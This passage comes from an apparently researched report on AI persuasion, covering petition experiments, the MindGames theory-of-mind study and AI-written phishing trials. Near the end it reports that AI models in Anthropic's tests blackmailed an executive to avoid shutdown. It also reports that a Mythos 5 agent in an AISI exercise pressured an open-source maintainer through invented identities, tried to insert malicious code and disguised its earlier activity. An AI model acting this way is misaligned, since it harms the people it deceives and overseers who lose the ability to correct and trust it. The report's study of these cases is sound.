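The second experiment, with 9,950 people in March 2026, compared eight ways of getting people to sign. Some appealed to feelings, by arousing empathy or outrage or by asking people to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing. Others tried to build commitment, for example by leading someone from a shared value to a stated intention to a promise, or by settling when and how they would act. One gave facts about the issue, and another explained what a single signature achieves. In the last, the AI read descriptions of all the methods and could use any of them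 or none.

The strategies for prompting action all outperformed the strategy that was best at changing attitudes, and they differed little from one another. This makes a correlation between attitude change and action hard to find, because if every method produces about as many signatures, there is little variation to predict. The experiments therefore give better evidence that an AI can prompt action without relying on facts than that attitudes and actions are unrelated.

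The gap may exist because many people who sign a petition already agree with it. Suppose Ruth's neighbor has always liked the wind farm. More facts about electricity bills may push his support from 80 to 90 on a slider, but he signs because somebody puts the form in front of him and asks him to do it now. Someone who opposes the wind farm might move 20 points after hearing the same facts and still not intend to sign.

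Counting facts is therefore a poor guide for a persuader who wants signatures, but that doesn't mean the persuader needs a model of each person. Most of the methods used the same instructions for everybody. One AI could choose among all the methods to suit each person's replies, and it did about as well as the AIs that used one method on everyone.

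## Persuading someone whose beliefs and wishes are hidden

If an argument works on almost everyone, a persuader has little need to understand the person hearing it. Testing whether an AI can work out what one individual knows and wants therefore requires a task that generic arguments cannot win. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) built one, a conversation game called MindGames, in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025 that reasons at length before answering, on the game, with people as well as a bot as targets.

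### A game in which telling everything loses

A persuader and a target exchange messages about three proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't change each of three things. In a scenario about AI policy, for example, these are safety, development speed and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects and has to get the target to choose one particular proposal. The target has its own likes and dislikes and knows only five of the effects.

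Suppose the campaigner wants Ruth to choose plan A for the hill above her house. Ruth values village income and bird life and doesn't care about visitor numbers.

| | Village income | Bird life | Visitor numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Rises (Ruth doesn't know) | No effect | Rises |
| Plan B | Rises (Ruth doesn't know) | Rises (Ruth doesn't know) | Falls |
| Plan C | Rises | Falls (Ruth doesn't know) | No effect |

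Ruth gives a plan one point for each thing she likes that it raises and subtracts a point for each one it lowers. She ignores effects she hasn't heard about.

| What Ruth knows | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what she knew at the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Also that A raises income and C harms birds | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Everything | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The campaigner wins by telling Ruth those two facts and keeping quiet about plan B. She stays with plan C if he says nothing and picks plan B if he tells her everything. Moore and colleagues used software to generate games that all have this structure.

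Which two facts the persuader must disclose to win depends on the listener. A farmer who regards birds as pests would like plan C even more after hearing that it harms them. A persuader who discloses facts at random wins at most 7.5% of games.

Moore and colleagues ran the game in two conditions. In the revealed condition, the persuader sees a list of what the target values and already knows, and can win with one well-chosen message. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to ask about these, judge when it has learned enough, and then decide what to disclose. Winning regularly in the hidden condition therefore requires planning theory of mind.

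### Associative and causal theory of mind

Most tests of theory of mind require a prediction about someone else's situation. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box while she is away, and the person being tested has to say where she will look for it. They can answer correctly by knowing that people look for things where they last saw them, without thinking about what Sally believes.

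Moore and colleagues call this associative theory of mind, the ability to predict behavior from the cues that usually go with it. Causal theory of mind is the ability to understand beliefs and desires as causes of behavior, and so to work out what Sally would do if somebody told her about the box. They argue that planning a disclosure takes causal understanding, because the persuader must predict the effect of a change it has not yet made. Associations may be enough in the revealed condition, where the persuader can match the target's listed likes to the listed effects.

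### A bot that follows only its values

In the first experiment, the target was a bot with assigned values. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and only facts about the proposals could change its choice. If two proposals tied, it kept the one it had preferred earlier. The 124 human persuaders had played the game for the 2025 study. The later experiments replaced the bot with people.

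| Target | Condition | Games won by o3 | Games won by humans | Questions per game (o3 / humans) | Facts disclosed per game (o3 / humans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% | 4.7 / 6.1 | 5.3 / 2.5 |
| Bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% | 3.3 / 3.4 | 4.0 / 2.4 |
| People playing assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% | 0.4 / 1.6 | 4.4 / 1.9 |
| People playing assigned values | Revealed | 66% | 35% | 2.2 / 1.4 | 3.7 / 1.7 |
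| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% | 0.6 / 1.3 | 5.1 / 2.6 |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% | 1.1 / 1.3 | 4.9 / 1.8 |

When the bot's values and knowledge were hidden, o3 did no better than a persuader choosing facts at random. It asked fewer questions than the humans did and disclosed about twice as many facts. Disclosing too many facts hurts a persuader's chances because the persuader cannot take them back, so once Ruth knows everything good about plan B, no later message will move her to plan A.

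In one conversation that Moore and colleagues reproduce, o3 spent three messages praising a proposal for speeding up AI development and raising public trust. In its fourth, it asked how the bot felt about these effects, and the bot replied that it disliked both. Later, o3 claimed that the effect on safety was a "10-point swing", although the game specifies only whether something rises or falls. The bot didn't change its choice.

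When o3 could see the bot's values and knowledge, it won about three times as often as the humans. The humans won 22% of these games and 29% of the games where that information was hidden. The difference could be chance, so the average person got no measurable benefit from an accurate description of the target. Players had to keep track of up to seventeen pieces of information, and the 2025 study suggests that many had trouble understanding the instructions. Individual results ranged from winning every game to winning none.

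### Why the models failed with the bot

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 shows no evidence of planning theory of mind. They concede that the failure could have other causes, such as trouble planning several steps ahead, remembering the game or keeping track of who knows what. The bot was also an unusually unhelpful partner, and it relied on another model, GPT-4o, to interpret the persuader's messages. In a check of 74 messages from all three experiments, a human rater found a disclosure in 34, and GPT-4o missed 8 of those.

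The 2025 study helps explain what went wrong, at least for o3's predecessor, o1-preview. In the hidden condition, o1-preview won about 20% of games with the ordinary instructions. Moore and colleagues then ran 20 games with each of several modified versions of the task. A hint that the persuader might want to ask about the target's preferences didn't help. After o1-preview saw an example of a winning game, it won 60%. When the rules required it to either ask a question or disclose a fact on every turn, it won 80%, close to the 78% in the revealed condition.

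With so few games these percentages are rough, but the large differences suggest that o1-preview could use information about the target and mostly failed to ask for it. Moore and colleagues argue that knowing what to ask is an essential part of theory of mind, since it requires some idea of what the other party might know or want. That is a fair point about understanding, but it matters less for how dangerous the model is, because anyone who wanted to use such a model as a persuader could instruct it when to ask and when to tell.

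GPT-4o and two Llama models asked more questions in the modified versions but did not win more often, so asking too few questions was not their only obstacle. o3 was not tested on any of these variants, so it is unknown whether the same change would have helped it.

### When the target is a person

In the second experiment, Moore and colleagues replaced the bot with people, assigned each person a set of values, and offered a bonus for choosing the proposal that best served those values. In the third, the targets acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a short survey asking, for example, whether people would prefer development speed to increase or decrease. Participants did not know whether the persuader was a human or o3.

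The human targets were much easier for o3 to persuade. In the hidden condition, it won 51% of games against people with assigned values and 43% against people with their own, although it asked only about one question every two games. It also won more often than the human persuaders, but in the hidden condition those differences could be due to chance.

Moore and colleagues argue that a model can persuade people without planning theory of mind, because o3 persuaded people but failed when success required it. If they are right, a high score on a persuasion test is poor evidence that a model understands minds.

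The human persuaders' behavior gives some support to this view. They asked 6.1 questions per hidden game with the bot but 1.3 to 1.6 with people. Moore and colleagues think planning theory of mind takes effort, so people use it only when they have to and otherwise rely on easier methods. They suggest that humans may have an advantage over o3 with listeners who weigh arguments carefully, but they have not tested this.

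### What people do that the bot does not

Someone who asks how plan A would affect wildlife reveals that she doesn't know and that she probably cares about wildlife. A persuader can learn about a person this way without asking, which makes the hidden condition more like the revealed one. o3 may have used such cues, in which case it had some understanding of its targets.

Moore and colleagues tested this by checking what the bot would have chosen after hearing the same facts as each person. In the hidden games with assigned values, the facts that o3 disclosed would have persuaded the bot only 2% of the time, while o3 persuaded real people 51% of the time. The figures for human persuaders were 2% and 34%. If the persuaders had used the volunteered information to pick the right facts, those facts should have persuaded the bot too, so something else must have moved people.

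Ties account for part of the difference. If Ruth hears only that plan A raises income, plans A and C each have one point. The bot would keep plan C, but a person might switch to A to be agreeable, since she would lose nothing by it. Across all the games with assigned values, people made the same choice as the bot in 61% of games. In 20% they made a different choice that was equally good on the facts they had heard, and in 19% they chose a proposal that was in fact better for them than the bot's choice, while the bot never made the better choice.

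So the people were not choosing foolishly. In some games, the persuader's proposal was also better for the target than the target's first choice, as plan A is better for Ruth than plan C. The people also saw on-screen instructions to listen to the other player to help them choose.

People also tolerate irrelevant facts and may be impressed by them. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 succeeded by flooding conversations with information, as the AIs in the British political experiments seemed to do. Their analysis gives this little support. The number of different game facts a persuader disclosed did not predict success after accounting for message length, and in the games with assigned values, persuaders who wrote longer messages were less successful. But a game with only nine facts is a poor test of whether a large volume of information persuades, and the count excludes claims that o3 made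 up.

In a conversation about ocean energy, o3 told a participant that reefs around the turbines would raise local biodiversity by more than 20% and that 2% of revenue from power sales would go to the town. The game contains no such figures. The bot responded only to the effects listed in the game, so these inventions did not help o3 persuade it, but they may have worked well on people, who had no way to check them. Moore and colleagues do not report how often o3 invented details, so we cannot tell from a few sample conversations how much of its success depended on them.

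### How firm the results with people are

Moore and colleagues planned to collect 200 games per condition in the experiment with assigned values, but reduced this to 100 because too many participants were dropping out. They then kept a game only if the target's first choice, made before any conversation, was the one that the assigned or estimated values predicted. That left 184 of 413 games with assigned values and 146 of 422 with people's own values.

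| | o3, hidden | o3, revealed | Humans, hidden | Humans, revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games kept, assigned values | 43 | 35 | 44 | 62 |
| Games kept, own values | 23 | 18 | 57 | 48 |

Targets made this choice before they met a persuader, so excluding games on this basis should not favor either side. But it leaves only people whose choices followed from their stated values. When the games used people's own values, the rule removed 72% to 78% of completed games with o3 and only 45% to 52% of those with human persuaders. The persuaders cannot have caused that gap, but the people left in the two groups may differ.

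The chance baseline is also too low for human targets. Moore and colleagues compared every success rate with 7.5%, the rate that random disclosure achieves against the bot. A person who chose again at random would land on the persuader's proposal a third of the time. Real people would not choose at random, but the study had no control group to show how many would have switched without persuasion. Human persuaders won 34% and 37% of the hidden games, so it is unclear how much they persuaded anyone. o3 won 10 of 23 hidden games with people's own values, but that sample is too small to distinguish its success rate from a third.

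These weaknesses don't affect the results with the bot, which rest on about 200 games per condition. But they weaken the claim that o3 persuades people well without understanding them, because that claim holds only if o3 really persuaded people in the hidden games.

### When o3 was told what people valued

The same experiments can support the opposite view, that accurate knowledge of a person helps a persuader a great deal. When people played with their own values, o3 won 17 of 18 games if it could see their survey answers and 10 of 23 if it could not. With the bot, the same kind of information raised o3's success rate from 6% to 65%. In the games with assigned values, the gain was 15 percentage points and could be due to chance.

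The gain with people's own values was large and statistically significant under Moore and colleagues' preregistered exclusion rule, but it was no longer significant when they put the excluded games back (p = 0.127). The original result, based on 41 games, may have been a fluke. But looser exclusions would also hide a real benefit of accurate knowledge, because they bring back people whose survey answers failed to predict their choices, and o3 presumably received less accurate information about those people. Some of them may also have favored the persuader's proposal from the start, which would count as a success in either condition.

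Giving o3 someone else's survey answers would show whether the answers have to be accurate to help. This would be similar to the swapped-reasons test for conspiracy believers.

The possible gain is much larger than the 0.43 percentage points that personal data added in the British political experiments. The first figure measures choices between proposals and the second measures movement on a scale, but the designs also differ in a way that could explain the gap. In MindGames, a persuader can fail by saying too much, so knowing the target is valuable. In an ordinary conversation about taxes, an extra fact that doesn't interest the listener does little harm. Knowing the listener should therefore matter most when the full facts favor a choice other than the one the persuader wants, as they do for a salesperson whose rival has the better product.

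An AI model that knows what the other side wants may not use that knowledge well. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had AI agents negotiate the sale of a car over ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. Some agents received a ranked summary of what the other side cared about. Their written reasoning showed that they understood it, but they did not reliably get better deals. When only the seller had the summary, it often simply gave the buyer what the buyer wanted, and the buyer did better and the seller worse than when neither had it.

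The results may differ because the agents had to use the knowledge in different ways. In the revealed games, o3 could win one choice by matching facts to values. The car seller also had to ask for something in return for each concession. Requiring the agents to write down such a trade before every offer did not make the final agreements more efficient. Cosentino and colleagues used Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-R1, both 2025 models, so newer ones may bargain better.

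### Newer models on similar tasks

o3's failure with the bot is not evidence about today's models. Nobody appears to have published MindGames results for a newer model, but researchers have tested newer ones on related tasks.

The closest study is *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026). The model had to create specified beliefs in fictional characters by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms, rather than by talking. For example, to make Sally wrongly believe that the marble is in the basket, it could let her see the marble there, send her out and then move it. Harder tasks required several such beliefs at once, or beliefs about what another character believes.

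Across 600 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only one of the six models to outperform the human participants. On the tasks that required false beliefs, success rates calculated from the published counts were about 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while two older Claude models almost always failed. GPT-5 can evidently plan a series of steps to change what someone believes, and lacking this ability was one possible explanation for o3's failure.

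However, the task leaves out the part of MindGames that was hardest for o3. The characters do whatever the model directs and believe what they see, so the model can work out their beliefs without asking, and it doesn't have to find out what they want. In that respect the task resembles the revealed condition, in which o3 already did well. Slater and colleagues add that GPT-5 may have relied on shortcuts, and that its success varied more than the humans' did across settings such as a hotel or a military base.

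Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested whether models keep track of what a partner knows. Two copies of a model, each playing a different profession, had to pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched nearly every time when both players knew each other's profession and when only one did. When neither knew, the sensible choice was a common word unrelated to either profession, and Gemini struggled to find it. Like o1-preview with the menu, it did better once the instructions told it to think about the other player's knowledge. The weaker models often confused what they knew with what their partner knew. Since neither player has to change the other's mind, the game tests only one part of planning theory of mind.

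Selling at a price that suits a buyer's hidden budget is closer to persuasion. In *PrefBench*, Lei (2026) had language models sell car options to simulated buyers whose willingness to pay the models could not see. The models closed more than 99% of the deals, but the best one earned an average profit of $6,749, barely more than random pricing ($6,572) and less than half of what a simple rule of gradual concessions earned ($14,774). The gap suggests that the models offered prices well below what many buyers would have paid, which the deal rate alone would not show. The buyers were programs following rules that Lei designed, so the profits are weak evidence about sales to real people.

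## Influencing one particular person

A persuader who wants to shift public opinion doesn't need to convince any particular voter, but someone who wants an official to sign a permit, a bank clerk to release a payment or a software maintainer to accept a piece of code needs that particular person to act. The AI that beat champion debaters moved opinions by 12.9 points on average, but nobody could tell from that average whether a particular opponent would change sides.

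### Fifty targets or one

Suppose a generic appeal has an independent 5% chance of working on each person. If the persuader needs only one person to agree and can try 50, the chance of success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If only one particular person can do what the persuader wants, the chance is 5%.

| How often the appeal works | Chance with one indispensable target | Chance of at least one success among 50 |
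|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 99% |
| 60% | 60% | almost 100% |

With many targets, knowing more about each one mainly saves effort. An appeal that works on 10% of people needs only 25 targets to reach the same 92% chance of persuading at least one. With a single target, the persuader can't make up for a weak appeal by sending it to more people.

The calculation assumes that any one success is enough and that people respond independently. If the first recipient warns the others, the chance falls, and if all 50 would react in the same way, it is only 5%. The calculation still holds if people's chances of giving in vary around an average of 5%. If one person in twenty always gave in and the rest never did, trying 50 people chosen at random would still succeed about 92% of the time, but trying one randomly chosen person 50 times would succeed only 5% of the time.

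A single target may also differ from the average person, and V, the value of knowing the listener, is an average over an audience. If 2% of people would move 50 points in response to an argument that doesn't move anyone else, giving them that argument adds only one point to the average. So V can be small, like the 0.43 points in the British experiments, even if knowing one particular person would produce a very large gain.

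### What personal details add to fraud messages

Fraud provides the best evidence about persuading someone to take a single action, because researchers can count clicks. Phishing messages imitate legitimate ones to get people to open a link or reveal information. Spear phishing tailors the message to the recipient.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested phishing emails on 101 people recruited around universities. Participants gave their affiliation and field, expected targeted marketing emails, and learned the real purpose only afterwards. Each received one of four kinds of email.

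| Email | What the sender knew | Share who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | The recipients were at a university | 12% |
| Written by human experts | The recipients were students or researchers | 54% |
| Written by AI | A profile that the AI compiled from public sources | 54% |
| Written by AI, with human corrections | The same kind of profile, checked by a person | 56% |

The AI's emails got about 4.5 times as many clicks as the spam, but the spam was weak in every respect, so the difference doesn't measure the value of personal facts. The experts' email is a better comparison. Everyone in the group that got it, about 25 people, received the same invitation to apply for interdisciplinary research projects, which suits almost anyone at a university. It did as well as AI emails that could mention the recipient's own work.

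About 40% of the people who explained their reaction to an AI email said its personal content made them trust it, compared with about 20% for the experts' email. But the two groups clicked at about the same rate. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference in click rates is about 28 points, so the study could have missed a substantial benefit from the profiles. Heiding and colleagues also doubt that one text would work on a larger and more varied group.

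Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial as part of a German university's security training for its 7,741 employees. They found public information about 4,010 employees and had small language models use it to write a personal email to most of them. Everyone else received a generic email written by an AI or a human.

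The personalized emails got clicks from 10.0% of recipients and the generic ones from about 4%. But most of the people who got generic emails had no public information online, and they may have used email differently from the others. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to some people in each of the groups with public information, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Public information about the recipient | Personalized, by AI | Generic, by AI | Generic, by a human |
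|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| A medium amount | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| A lot | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None found | (not sent) | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Averaged over the three groups with public information, about 10% clicked on a personalized email and 6% on a generic one. Personalized emails therefore got about 1.8 times as many clicks, compared with nearly three times as many in the headline result. If an attacker needed a click from any one of 50 such employees, personalizing the emails would raise the chance of success from about 95% to over 99%. With one chosen employee, it would raise the chance from 6% to 10%. Some of the gain may also come from the emails' topics, since the personalized ones were about things like conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones were about a staff survey or a password.

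The people the AI knew most about were the least likely to click. Czybik and colleagues found that with a long profile, the models paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details, so the emails became less specific to the recipient. These people may also be more careful in general. Either way, collecting more facts did not help the AI understand the recipient better.

A security researcher wrote to 100 of the employees using the same kind of public information, spent seven minutes on each, and got clicks from 24.2%. Human skill clearly mattered here, whereas the AI had beaten the experts in conversations about policy. But the comparison is unfair to current AI, because Czybik and colleagues deliberately used small models that an attacker could run privately. None of these fraud trials used a frontier model from 2026.

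In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers about their jobs, and GPT-4o used the answers to write simulated phishing emails at several levels of personal detail. When the model knew only the workplace, participants said they would open the link in 31.9% of cases. When it also knew their name, job title, responsibilities, a coworker's name and a shared project, they said so in 43.0%. Participants knew that every email was fake and clicked on nothing real, so the percentages can't be used to predict behavior at work.

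Of participants' comments on personal relevance, 67% described it as a reason to believe the email and 33% as a reason for suspicion, usually because a detail was wrong or vague. One participant noticed that the email asked for lesson plans, which they never write. Emails with correct details also failed when they came through an unexpected channel, for instance when the company would normally have phoned.

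The additional details also made people who didn't want to click less likely to report the email. Reports made up 37% of their responses with the least information and 28% with the most. Organizations rely on reports to warn other employees, so if real workers behave the same way, personal details help an attacker with many targets both by fooling more of them and by making it less likely that the others are warned.

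Many attackers don't bother with such details. Earlier research cited in *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) found that most attackers who send fraudulent mail from hijacked accounts, a practice called *lateral phishing*, use generic text. This makes sense when any victim will do. AI may change this by making tailored messages cheap. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, the journal version of their 2024 experiment, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) estimate that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable.

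### A believable message and an understood person

The personal facts in these emails mostly made the sender seem legitimate. A message that names a real coworker looks as if it comes from someone inside the organization. Nearly every colleague shares the recipient's reason for acting, such as finishing a routine task or taking up an opportunity.

Suppose the wind farm needs a signature from Daniel, a planning officer at the council. A message that mentions the right application and his manager's name will look genuine, but the sender could have copied both from the council's website. The sender would still not know that Daniel is holding the file back because a colleague once took the blame for a hasty approval. An honest campaigner who knew this could better predict which offer would change his decision, and could propose an independent review to share the responsibility.

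The trials of fraud messages show that verifiable details about a person's work can raise click rates. They don't test whether it helps to know what the person worries about and hopes for, because the requested action was something people do every day without much thought. An experiment could separate the two by giving some senders only the work details and others only an accurate account of the person's worries and hopes.

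People also differ in what they find credible. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) tested emails on 112 people and found that the same cues led some people to avoid a message and others to fall for it. These differences average out across many targets, but a sender with only one target has to know which kind of person that target is.

### One private fact as leverage

A single accurate fact can also matter because the target wants to keep it secret. According to The Decoder, Anthropic published tests in 2025 in which 16 leading models from several developers worked as email agents in simulated companies, with access to sensitive data and the ability to send messages without a human checking them.

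In the best-known scenario, the AI learned from company emails that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. According to Anthropic's account, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Claude Opus 4 threatened to tell his wife and superiors about the affair. Other developers' models behaved similarly. LawAI quotes private reasoning in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 described using the executive's sensitive information as its "best strategic move".

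The company, the executive and the affair were all fictional. Fortune (2025) reports that the models normally refused harmful requests but sometimes resorted to blackmail when they could not reach their goals ethically. It also reports that Anthropic had designed the tests to force the models into certain choices, and that Anthropic knew of no such behavior in real use at the time. Threats also fall outside this report's definition of persuasion, which excludes force, though a manipulator who wants one person to do one thing may use them anyway.

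The AI needed little understanding of this man in particular. Almost any married executive would want to keep an affair secret, so the only personal detail it needed was the affair itself. It did have to recognize that knowing about the affair gave it power over his decision. That takes some understanding of what people want, but much less than the hidden-preference games required, because the emails contained everything relevant.

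The tests measured whether the models would send a threat, not whether it would work. A real executive might ignore the threat, confess to his wife, or call the security team and bring the shutdown forward. Predicting his response would require a model of him in particular. A persuader with only one target and one chance could fail completely by guessing wrong.

### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to influence a real person who had not agreed to take part in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed the case on August 4. Its *Incident Report* describes how seven models worked on cybersecurity challenges in simulated networks across 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

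In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Changes to the project needed approval from a maintainer, one of the people who look after the code. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no evidence that the incident caused real-world harm.

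The agent nearly persuaded a second person. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, a student had noticed the malicious code and warned the maintainer. Two accounts run by the agent argued with him. He didn't know they were run by an AI, and he later told Reuters that he had begun to doubt his conclusion. He confirmed that he was right by running the code in an isolated environment.

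The agent's main tactic was to make it look as if an independent person agreed with it. This tactic works on people in general and needs no knowledge of an individual's motives. It also undermines the common safeguard of requiring two people to approve a decision. If each has a 5% chance of giving in, an appeal that has to convince both will succeed only 0.25% of the time. A persuader who can fake the second person's approval has to convince only the first, so the chance of success is 5% again.

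iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent had also mistaken two unconnected developers for legitimate targets in the exercise because of coincidental matches in its research. It had drawn a false conclusion about their role from true facts about them. Even if the maintainer had approved the code, the agent would have been no closer to solving its challenge.

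AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to. AISI could not be certain that the agent always understood it was dealing with real people. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its own October assessment, called the agent's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

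One maintainer's refusal is weak evidence about how well such tactics work, since a method that succeeds with nine people in ten still fails with the tenth. In this case, it helped that people could inspect the code and did not have to decide whether to trust its author. A bank clerk who phones a customer back on a known number has a similar defense. An official weighing a matter of judgment usually has nothing so decisive to check. AISI notes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

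### Persuasion over months

In all these cases, the persuader was a stranger. Someone who uses a companion chatbot, a program designed to act as a friend or partner, may talk to it every day for a year. General assistants can also keep notes from earlier conversations. Without searching the web, such a system could come much closer to having a model of the individual user than any persuader in the experiments described so far.

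A companion would have far more text to draw on. Parents in the vaccine trial typed 67 words on average, while someone who writes 200 words a day to a companion produces 73,000 in a year, about a thousand times as many. Those words would also include things that no survey covers, such as whom the person resents, what they regret and how they behave when tired.

More importantly, the system could learn by trial and error. If a persuader makes a single attempt and fails, that may end the matter. Over months, a companion could use small, harmless suggestions to find out whether this person responds to figures, to flattery or to the thought of disappointing a friend, and only then make the important request. Con artists who court a victim for months before asking for money work this way. The person might also come to trust the companion, which would make them easier to persuade even if it had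 learned nothing about them.

This evidence doesn't show that a long record would make an AI more persuasive. In the German phishing trial, the longest profiles led to the fewest clicks, and an AI with a year of someone's conversations might also miss the one remark that matters. Personal data also added little in the British experiments, though those used far less data than a year of conversations would provide.

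The experiments on opinions each tested a single message or conversation, so they show only how the effect of one attempt fades. A companion could repeat its case every week, and the experiments cannot show whether the effects would then fade, hold steady or add up. They also did not test whether a persuader that remembers a person gets better at predicting that person's choices over time.

A trial could measure this with people who agreed beforehand that the assistant might sometimes try to influence them. Researchers would randomly assign each person to an assistant with its real memory of them, one with no memory, or one with another user's memory, as in the swapped-reasons test. After several months, every assistant would ask its user to do the same small thing, such as sign up for a class. If 5% agreed without memory and 10% with it, about 430 people per group would be enough to detect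 the difference reliably.

Before each of many small requests, the researchers should also ask the assistant to predict whether this user will agree. The accuracy of its predictions would directly measure how well it models that person. For a single target, this is better evidence than whether the final request succeeded, because one success could be luck.

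## What the persuasion evidence does to the argument from missing world models

According to the skeptical argument about language models, persuasion requires an accurate model of the person being persuaded, which an assistant would have if it could predict each user's choices.

1. Influencing people requires an accurate model of their beliefs and motives.
2. Systems that learn from text have no such models.
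3. Therefore these systems cannot be dangerous persuaders.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true and "model" means the same thing in each.

### Who defends which step

The best-known skeptics have each defended only part of this argument.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, is the most prominent defender of something like the second premise. According to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Korea Herald report, he said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that the next breakthrough in AI would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world, not from language models. He pointed out that nobody has built a fully self-driving car, although any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice. He thinks language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable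 sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict. A world model would learn physical laws and causes, and so predict the results of actions.

LeCun has taken this position all year. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that they are useful for writing code but "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all".

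These are claims about robots, cars and general intelligence, and the persuasion experiments don't contradict them. An AI that wins an argument about pensions may still be unable to work for weeks as a general agent. But LeCun also says that language is easy for machines and the real world is hard. A typed conversation about pensions consists of language, so someone who agrees with him has some reason to expect language models to be better at persuading than at driving. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he dismisses a much larger danger, but someone can agree with him about extinction and still worry about how chatbots affect elections.

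Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, also argues that language models fail to build reliable models of the world. He points out that they can recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves. Yet he warned the US Senate in May 2023 that they would produce persuasive lies on an unprecedented scale. He therefore accepts something like the second premise but rejects the conclusion that language models are harmless.

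The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come closest to the argument's conclusion, but they don't rely on its premises. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They reasoned that chance limits how well anyone can do at such tasks, and that trained people are already close to the limit. Their prediction is narrower than the conclusion because it doesn't cover changing opinions when the listener loses nothing by agreeing. *At a glance*, their list of their main essays up to August 2026, includes no later title about persuasion.

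People on both sides of the debate about AI assume that a persuader must understand the listener. Some are reassured because they think machines can't understand anyone, while others are alarmed because they think machines with enough data will understand everyone. If the assumption is false, neither group's reasoning holds.

### Opinions, signatures and one particular person

Whether influence requires an accurate model of the listener depends on what the persuader wants.

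The evidence is against the premise that changing people's opinions on policy requires an accurate model of them. In the British experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, personal data increased persuasion by only 0.43 percentage points. The AI that later beat champion debaters apparently knew nothing about its partners except what they typed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that human persuaders who made more claims tended to do better, so supplying a lot of information seems to work for people as well as machines.

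A defender of the premise can reply that the AI built a model of each person during the conversation. Nobody has ruled this out, but it wouldn't help the skeptical argument, because it would mean that systems that learn from text can have such models. If the AI didn't model its listeners, then persuasion doesn't require such models.

Getting people to act is different, but it doesn't seem to require a model of each person either. In the second of two experiments in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AIs with the same instructions for everybody raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The AIs were also told not to reveal that they were trying to persuade anyone.

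The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause, while the attitude changes came mostly from people who did not. In conditions where participants reported learning more, attitudes changed more, but no more people signed. A campaigner who wants signatures would therefore gain most from knowing who already agrees with him. He can learn that single fact by asking, and it would help him decide whom to approach but do little to help him decide what to say.

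One result points slightly the other way. The AI that could combine methods freely collected the most signatures, though only modestly more than the best single method. It may have judged each person accurately and chosen methods to suit them, or gained by using several appeals on everyone. All of this evidence concerns easy actions, since signing takes only a minute and an email address.

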